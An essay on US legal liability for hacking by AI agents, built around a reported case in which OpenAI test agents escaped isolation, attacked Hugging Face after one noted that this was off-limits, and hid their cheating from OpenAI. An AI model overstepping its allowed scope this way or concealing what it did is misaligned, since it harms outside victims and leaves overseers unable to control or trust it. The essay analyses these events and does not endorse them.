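In the Hugging Face case, one agent recorded that its task was to attack the test target and not Hugging Face, and later carried on anyway. A jury could easily infer intent if a person had done that. If the court attributed this intent to OpenAI, Hugging Face could sue under the CFAA and recover the cost of its investigation and repairs. OpenAI could reply that other agents refused to take part, but a company is not excused because most of its employees behaved well. A better reply would be that the agents hid their cheating from OpenAI. Concealment by a person is evidence of guilty knowledge, but here it is also evidence that the company did not know about the cheating.

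Attributing an AI agent's intention to its owner would be harsher on a small owner. If a florist's booking agent broke into a supplier's system to check a price, the florist would count as an intentional hacker despite never intending the break-in, and might face punitive damages. The victim could suffer too, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended, and an insurer that would have paid for the florist's carelessness might refuse to pay.

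### Judging people by what they should have done

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who teach at Yale Law School, take the opposite view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), accepting that AI programs do not have intentions as people do. They worry that laws that depend on intention might therefore give immunity to anyone who uses such a program. They would judge the people and companies who design, deploy and use AI by objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was thinking. Gervais and Nay quote the two strategies that Ayres and Balkin find in existing law. A court can ascribe an intention, for example by presuming that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or it can require reasonable behaviour.

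If a court presumed that OpenAI intended the foreseeable consequences of its test, the dispute would be about how it isolated the agents. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse to attack software, so it could foresee that they might attack outside systems if they escaped. OpenAI would answer that the models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. The forbidden internet access in May weakens that answer, because it was a sign that the isolation was not working as intended.

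Requiring reasonable care instead would make the case an ordinary negligence claim, so a court would not have to decide what an agent intended. But courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence claims. Congress could avoid this problem by adding a standard of care to the CFAA's civil claim, making companies liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by their agents. It would also have to repeal or narrow the ban on claims for negligently designed software. Hugging Face could then recover its response costs by proving that OpenAI should have run its monitor and that the monitor would have prevented the break-in. For compensation, this is more straightforward than attributing intentions to a defendant.

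### Making reckless design or deployment the wrong

A third approach treats the decision to build or release a dangerous agent as the wrongful act. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They need not want the harm or foresee exactly how it will happen. Gervais and Nay prefer this approach for criminal law. They think releasing a powerful system in a high-risk field without adequate safeguards may be reckless, because developers know such systems can behave unpredictably. But that general knowledge should not be enough by itself, or every release would be a crime.

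It is uncertain whether OpenAI was reckless in this sense. One team saw warning signs that managers later failed to understand, so perhaps no single person was aware of the whole risk. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to add together what the bank's employees knew. A prosecutor could try the same argument against OpenAI. But combining what employees knew does not prove that anybody consciously ignored the danger, and OpenAI could say that it was merely careless in failing to connect the warning signs.

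Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA and apply to criminal and civil cases. Roll Call summarises the plan as liability for reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, says a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. The federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both developers and operators.

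On this description, the standard for developers is closer to negligence than to recklessness. The leading developers test how well their models can hack, so they could hardly deny knowing about this ability, and the only real dispute would be whether their safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would have difficulty defending itself as a developer, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability and OpenAI was not running its monitor. Its position as an operator would be stronger, since nobody has shown that it knew what the agents would do.

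The bill would expose ordinary owners to little liability. The florist would be liable only for knowingly running a dangerous agent, and a victim would have to seek compensation from the developer or under ordinary negligence law. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a false tip to the police or an invented accusation against a programmer.

Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* on October 1 that they had, while LaCasse wrote the next day that they planned to. Even if they have introduced it, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

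Members of Congress disagree about whether a new law is needed. After a House hearing on December 2, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Democrats wanted new security guardrails for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* (White) reports that subcommittee members indicated that current legislation might be adequate. Better enforcement would help with unfair business practices, but the CFAA would still require intent.

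### Punishment without a guilty mind

One objection to closing the gap through criminal law is that nobody should be punished for something a machine did unforeseeably. Criminal law traditionally requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. In *Morissette v United States* (1952), a man took used bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them for scrap, believing the government had abandoned them. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction for theft because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he meant to steal. An owner whose agent unexpectedly hacks a stranger seems even less guilty, since Morissette at least took the casings himself. In *Elonis v United States* (2015), a case about threats posted on Facebook, the Court held that a conviction could not rest only on how a reasonable person would have understood the words. Objective standards are therefore much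 easier to defend in a civil claim than in a prosecution.

Supporters of criminal liability can answer that the law already punishes companies, which have no minds. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose employees had given a customer illegal discounts. This precedent gives them limited support, because the court attributed to the railway the guilt of employees who knew what they were doing, and an AI agent has no guilt to attribute. The forum proposal to treat a model's acts as its deployer's own has the same weakness when it extends to crimes.

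*United States v Park* (1975) is a closer precedent. Park, the president of a supermarket chain, was convicted because rats had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. He had not intended this, but he had the authority to prevent it and failed to. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, although it accepted that an officer who was powerless to prevent the problem would have a defence. Park was fined $250, whereas Murphy has said that executives could go to prison for hacking by their companies' agents. Without proof of a guilty mind, prison is much harder to justify than a small fine.

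Recklessness avoids most of the objection because it punishes people for a risk they knowingly took. In some cases Krook would go further and impose strict liability on users who run commonly known risks and on developers whose systems cause public harm. He also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails. That offence keeps the link between guilt and punishment, but it would need an exception for responsible testing. OpenAI removed some of its models' guardrails to find out how dangerous the models were. A developer that was afraid to run such tests would know less about its own product.

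The objection is much weaker when applied to compensation. A company can pay for harm it did not intend without being condemned as a criminal, as an employer does when it pays for a driver's mistake. Congress could keep the intent requirement for prosecutions but remove it from the civil claim, so that a victim such as Hugging Face could seek the cost of rebuilding its machines without proving intent. The CLAIM Act, which would hold developers responsible even if they had taken care, would not require proof of intent either.
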